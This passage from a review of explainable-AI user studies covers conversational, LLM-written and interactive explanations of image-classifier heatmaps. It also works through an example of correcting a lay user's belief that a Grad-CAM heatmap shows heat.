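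The conversation improved both people's choices and their ratings. With Grad-CAM, the gain was half a question out of five, but people had little room to improve. Reading alone changed little, and people found the explanations slightly less useful after looking at them longer. The researchers suggest that people got frustrated trying to work out the explanations alone.

The ratings rose by nearly the same amount for both methods, although task results differed greatly. After the conversation, people who had seen LIME rated their understanding at 5.30 and still chose the wrong network almost half the time. People who had seen Grad-CAM rated theirs at 5.43 and were wrong 8% of the time. People may therefore feel they understand largely because their questions were answered. The researchers did not check whether the additional trust was justified.

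The researchers had chosen photographs for which the better networks had more sensible explanations. Explanations are not always faithful and do not always help someone choose a network. If people had failed with unhelpful explanations, the researchers could not have told whether the people or the explanations were at fault.

This choice limits what the 92% means, because someone can score well just by picking the heatmap that covers the most of the animal and the least of the background. The experts may have passed on some form of this rule. The written instructions were to choose the network that people believed "best explains its prediction", which concerns the explanation more than accuracy. The study does not show that people would notice when a weak network had a tidy heatmap, or when a label was wrong.

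The study also doesn't show how much the conversation itself contributed, because people in the reading group never received the facts that the experts gave in their answers. A page of common questions and answers might have worked as well, and would have been much cheaper, but the study didn't test one.

### Replacing the expert with a model

An app with many users cannot provide an expert to chat with each of them, so Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, trained a chatbot called EMCEE to do it. They started with LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes in images as well as text, and had it write 2,000 imaginary conversations about explanations. A second program removed replies that it classified as false. The researchers then trained the model on the remaining text. They carried out this process for five rounds in all.

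Sixty participants took the same kind of test as in 2023. Twenty talked with EMCEE, 20 talked with the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 only read. The study covered four methods (Grad-CAM, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP), so each group had just five people per method. In the table, the figures for all methods combined are averages of the four methods' results.

| | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
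| Best network chosen, all methods | 45% → 47% | 46% → 54% | 46% → 67% |
| Best network chosen, Grad-CAM only | 80% → 84% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 92% |
| Self-rated understanding, all methods (1–7) | 4.15 → 4.10 | 3.90 → 4.70 | 3.90 → 5.20 |
| Trust, all methods (1–7) | 4.05 → 4.08 | 4.14 → 4.44 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

With Grad-CAM, EMCEE matched the human experts' 92%. But with only five people answering five questions each, the improvement was from 20 right answers out of 25 to 23. The evidence for all four methods together is stronger, and the difference between the groups' gains was statistically significant. The researchers again used photographs for which the better networks had more sensible explanations, so the same rule of thumb would have worked.

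A chatbot can also give false answers. Three people checked 30 replies from each model and rated 83% of EMCEE's as factually correct, compared with 72% of LLaVA-1.5's. The conversations averaged about 23 turns, of which roughly 11 would have been replies, so a person talking with EMCEE received about two wrong answers if the sample was typical. In one of the imaginary conversations, the model stated that Grad-CAM has no limitations. A user who believed this would trust the heatmap more while understanding it less. The filter caught this reply, but it classified only 79.5% of new sentences correctly.

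LLaVA-1.5 was already old in 2025, and current models probably make fewer factual mistakes. But more fluent answers can create a different problem. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 306 people decided whether applicants should get a loan. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice with explanations and could change their minds. Some explored the explanations on a dashboard, and others through conversation.

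The conversation improved understanding and trust only slightly compared with the dashboard. People in both groups followed the AI too often when it was wrong, and conversations run by a language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that both formats gave people an illusion of understanding the system in depth. Their data were tables of income and credit history, so the size of the effect may differ for photographs. The result is still a reason to test whether chatbot users can reject wrong labels, which neither conversation study with images did.

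### Text written by a language model

A simpler option is to put a written explanation beside the picture, so that people don't have to know what to ask. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can read images, write these explanations for seven scenarios. The 128 online participants went through all seven scenarios twice, once with the explanations and once without, in random order.

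On five-point scales, the texts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 (from 3.61 to 3.96) and perceived trust by 0.26 (from 3.76 to 4.01). Only one of the seven scenarios used an image, which showed a circuit board with a heatmap over a suspected defect. The others used charts of tabular data or highlighted words. Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53, but one image is little evidence about images in general.

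None of these results measure comprehension, because participants only rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works". In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, more than a third of the people with the least accurate heatmaps agreed with a similar statement, although their group did little better than chance. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could produce an illusion of understanding. They also found that trust tended to rise more in people whose perceived understanding rose more, but an illusion of understanding would have the same effect.

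Some participants may not have read closely. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the texts, a difference that could be due to chance, and 53 of the 128 failed at least one attention check. The results were similar for the 75 who passed every check. About 59% of participants reported using explanation tools at least weekly, which would be unusual for lay people. Less frequent users gained more from the texts.

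The language model's text for the circuit board included information that is not in the heatmap. It explained that the colours mark where the network found an anomaly, not why, but it also cited an earlier study in which heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The researchers had prompted the language model to include accuracy improvements where available, and these figures may well have made readers trust the prediction more. The rise in trust therefore can't be credited solely to a clearer explanation of the heatmap.

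A greater risk is that a language model explaining the heatmap will invent reasons. Suppose ResNet-50 labels a photograph "boxer" and the Grad-CAM heatmap is red over the dog's head. A language model knows what boxers look like, so it may write that the network recognised the short muzzle and the dark mask. But the heatmap's 49 numbers only indicate which regions of the photograph mattered for the label, not which features the network recognised there.

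A designer can test whether the language model is inventing reasons by giving it the same heatmap with a different label. If the text for "boxer" mentions a short muzzle and the text for "bulldog" mentions a wrinkled face, the reasons came from the label and not from the heatmap. The designer can also try a heatmap from a network with random weights, since any confident reason for that network's label must be invented. The safest text is a fixed template, which is duller but leaves no room for invented reasons. Software fills in the label, the checked confidence score and the highlighted area.

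Text can also make people too willing to accept wrong answers. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who knew the subject but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw the AI's suggested finding alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

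People relied too much on the AI when they saw only text. Adding the heatmap reduced this, and the combination was the most useful display, possibly because readers can compare the text with the picture and notice when they don't fit. A model trained on real radiology reports wrote the texts. It received the AI's finding as an input, so the texts supported that finding whether or not it was correct. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the AI was wrong, explanations with more correct information misled people into agreeing with it. Checking each sentence for accuracy is therefore not enough to make a text safe.

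Good text does not make up for an unconvincing heatmap. *LLEXICORP* (2025) describes a system that explains convolutional networks to end users with visual patterns, highlighted areas and written summaries. Participants agreed with the highlighted areas only 61% of the time. When they accepted both the pattern and the area, they found the explanation useful 89% of the time. The final summaries added little. Both percentages come from participants' ratings, not from tests.

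### Letting people adjust the explanation

Another approach is to let people explore for themselves. In 2025, *Interactivity x Explainability* reported a study of 24 people with varying knowledge of machine learning and birds. They tried mock-ups of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, lists of concepts, and prototypes. Each kind came in a fixed version and three interactive ones:

- **Filters** were sliders that hid or revealed parts of the explanation by importance. For heatmaps, the slider enlarged or shrank a mask.
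- **Overlays** appeared when people moved the cursor. Over a heatmap, they named the nearest part of the bird.
- **Edits** let people change six features of the bird, such as a red wing to a blue one, and see whether the label and the explanation changed.

Participants liked the overlays best for connecting the picture with names of body parts, and 12 of them said that filters made explanations less overwhelming. But their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. An overlay can show a user that the red area is the beak, but not which aspect of the beak mattered.

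Edits had the most mixed reception. Half of the participants found them overwhelming, because changing the bird also changed the explanation. Nine had trouble with the number of possible birds, since six features with two options each give 64. In 61 of 72 trials, people made one change at a time and undid it before trying the next. Yet 20 participants found edits useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six used them to correct their own misunderstanding of a fixed explanation. For example, one person changed a part of the bird and watched the chart to work out why some concepts were crossed out.

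The researchers recommend allowing only one edit at a time, limiting the number of options, and starting with a clear fixed view. They warn that people might keep editing until the explanation confirms what they already believed. Everyone in the study had an academic or research affiliation and about two minutes per mock-up, so the general public might find the edits harder. Mock-ups also cannot show whether someone has understood a real network.

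In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look…*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) built controls for CHM-Corr, the bird classifier that compares patches of photographs. Users could choose which of the 49 patches it compared, and it then returned a new label with new examples. In one case, CHM-Corr had used only patches from a bird's body and answered "summer tanager". When the user added the beak, it correctly answered "cardinal".

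The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the classifier's original label was right. Half of the labels were wrong.

| | Fixed explanation | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions correct | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Right labels accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.1% | 59.4% |

None of these differences is large enough to suggest that the controls helped. People did use the controls, about twice per photograph, and the classifier's response seems to have influenced their decisions. They rejected a wrong label 52.6% of the time when the classifier kept it after they changed the patches, compared with 65.4% when it switched to the correct label. They may have taken an unchanged label as a sign that it was right, although the photographs in the two cases also differed.

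Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of the birds were clearly visible in the middle of the picture, so users had little to correct. Controls for steering the classifier's attention might help more in cluttered scenes. There is no evidence yet that such controls improve lay people's comprehension or decisions.

### A worked case

One participant in the 2023 conversations asked about a Grad-CAM heatmap: "how do they figure out the heat since the animal isn't generating heat". The participant saw a problem with taking the heatmap to show real warmth but had no other interpretation.

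Suppose the same person uses an app that labels a photograph "boxer" and colours the dog's head red. Before correcting anyone, the designer needs a question that shows whether the misunderstanding is there:

> Someone photographs a china dog, leaves it in a freezer overnight, and takes a second photo that looks exactly the same. Would the colours on the two photos be different?

Someone who believes that the colours show warmth will expect the frozen dog to be bluer. It will not be, because the software receives only the photograph, and identical photographs give identical heatmaps. Asking whether a china dog could be red at all would be less useful. Some participants in the study assumed that lifeless objects could be warmer than their surroundings, so they could answer yes and still believe that the colours show warmth.

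If the person answers "yes", a suitable reply would be:

> The software estimated roughly how much each part of your photo raised the score for "boxer", and it coloured the parts that raised it most in red. It could have used green instead. The colours don't show temperature, because the software had only your photo and the program that labelled it. They also don't show what about the head raised the score, or whether "boxer" is the right breed.

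The second sentence removes the need to assume a heat sensor, and the third gives the person something to believe instead. The last sentence guards against a new mistake, which a correction can easily introduce. "Red means the program recognised the boxer by its face" would also correct the belief about heat, but it would imply that the label is right and that the network responded to the face as a face.

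The designer should then check that the person has understood the correction by using a new example, such as two identical photographs of a kettle, one taken when it was hot and one when it was cold. Repeating the question about the china dog would only test the person's memory. A second question, "What about the dog's head raised the score?", can check for the next likely misreading. The right answer is that the heatmap does not show this.

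If the person wants to know more, the designer can offer a test that hides part of the photo. Suppose the label changes to "sofa" both when a grey patch covers the head and when the head is blurred. The designer could then say, "When we hid the head in this photo, the program stopped answering 'boxer', so it probably relied on something in that area. We don't know what, and it may rely on other things in other photos." If the label changes only with the grey patch, the patch itself may be the cause, and the designer can only say that the test was inconclusive.
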